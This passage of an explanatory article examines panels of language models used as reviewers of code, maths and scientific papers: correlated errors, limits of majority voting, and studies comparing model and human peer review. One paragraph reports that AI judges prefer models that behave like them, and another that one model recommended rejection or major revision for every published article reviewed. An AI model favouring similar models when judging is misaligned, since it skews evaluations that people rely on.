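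The average correlation of 0.61 between reviewers' scores in Margalit and colleagues' ranking can't be used as r in this formula, because it also reflects useful agreement about which answers really are better. To estimate r, an organiser needs to subtract the answers' true quality, or a good independent estimate of it, from the scores before comparing the reviewers.

The formula is for average scores, but votes on right and wrong answers have the same problem. Suppose that each model gives the right verdict on 80% of solutions and that their errors are independent. A majority of three is then right 89.6% of the time, and a majority of nine 98.0%. Now suppose that every model misreads the request on 10% of problems, as C misread "distinct", and that the rest of their errors are independent. Each model is still right 80% of the time, but a majority of three is right only 86.9% of the time,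 and no larger panel can exceed 90%. On the problems that all the models misread, the vote is unanimous but wrong.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models on two leaderboards and a task screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random from three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

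Models with the same developer or architecture had more similar errors, which supports mixing families on a panel. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed, so the best individual reviewers may add the least to one another's reviews. A weaker model that makes different mistakes could in theory add more, but only if its own errors don't outweigh the benefit.

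Some of this overlap arises because certain questions are hard for everyone. The working paper *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, August 2026) examined 27,842 questions that the same models had answered. The models' median agreement, adjusted for chance, was 0.498. After a further adjustment for the difficulty of each question, the median correlation was −0.018, so on average the models had little in common beyond finding the same questions hard. A separate test of ten models found a small remaining link of 0.068 between families. Groups of models that failed together barely matched the companies that had made them, so the number of developers is a poor measure of how many independent reviewers a panel has.

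These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Kim and colleagues, because failing on the same question is different from giving the same wrong answer. If three models fail on a hard question in different ways, the organiser can see that they disagree, but if they all choose the same tempting wrong answer, there is no such warning. Replacing one model with another may help if the error comes from shared training, but not if the question is too hard for every available model. Unclear instructions are another cause to check for. In Zinner's tests, severely conflicting instructions made the models fail together about four times as often.

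Shared mistakes can also distort the ranking. Suppose D solves a problem correctly and four other models reach the same wrong answer. Every reviewer gives 8 to solutions that match its own answer and 3 to the rest. Each of the four gets three 8s and a 3 from D, for an average of 6.75, while D gets only 3s. D comes last even though no model scored its own solution and the solutions were anonymous.

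Reviewers may favour similar models more generally. Goel and colleagues (2025), whom Awuni and colleagues cite, found that AI judges prefer models that behave like them. If strong models are becoming more alike, a strong model with unusual but correct answers could lose points when its peers review it. Removing related models from the reviewers wouldn't fix this, because models from different companies can also behave alike.

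### Papers and problems with a checkable answer

Papers are unusually hard for a panel to judge. A paper can be correct and still be uninteresting, too narrow or poorly compared with earlier work, and no automated test can settle whether it deserves acceptance. Human reviewers disagree about this too. A model whose score differs from theirs may have made a mistake, or it may only weight the criteria differently.

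*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 300 papers submitted to one conference. The conference had rejected 100 of them, accepted 100 as posters and chosen 100 for talks, a greater honour. All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but only the human scores also separated talks from posters. The human scores again had an advantage, because they had helped the conference decide. The models complained more often than people about missing comparisons with other methods, and less often about computing costs.

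Models also differ greatly in how strict they are with papers. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four models review 200 articles already published in journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. One model recommended major revision or rejection for every article, while another did so for only 17.5%. Some published papers are flawed, but a reviewer that objects to every paper doesn't help an editor identify them.

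The models also reviewed versions of the same articles that each contained one planted methodological or statistical flaw, so the correct answer was known. They found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws, a large difference between reviewers on a test that doesn't depend on human taste. Harsh reviews aren't necessarily thorough, since even the best model missed about four in ten of them.

A panel does better when it only has to check for something specific. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (November 2026) used three judges from different model families to decide whether AI reviews had detected known errors in scientific papers. On machine learning papers, one GPT-5.5 setup ranked first whichever family the researchers removed from the panel. The second- and third-place systems, only 3.3 percentage points apart, swapped places in two of six variations. The judges could still share a blind spot,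 but their task left far less room for differences in taste than judging how good a paper is.

The opposite result, that AI reviews are already better than human ones, depends partly on who judges them. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. Heng Li (2026) replies in *Is AI review better than human review?* that King and Worthington used ChatGPT to compare reviews by Claude Opus with human ones, and that AI models think alike. An AI judge's preference for AI reviews is weak evidence when the dispute is about whether models share the same standards. King and Worthington also asked former editors, but Li doubts that editors who hadn't read the papers closely could judge the depth of a review.

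Disputes between reviewers are usually easier to settle for code or maths than for papers, because someone can run a test or a calculation. The finding that eight models are worth fewer than three people on papers therefore doesn't apply directly to code or maths. Reviewers can still make the same errors, though, especially where the request is ambiguous or the tests are incomplete. An organiser can measure this risk by having the panel review a sample of problems with an answer key and counting how often its reviewers approve the same wrong solution.
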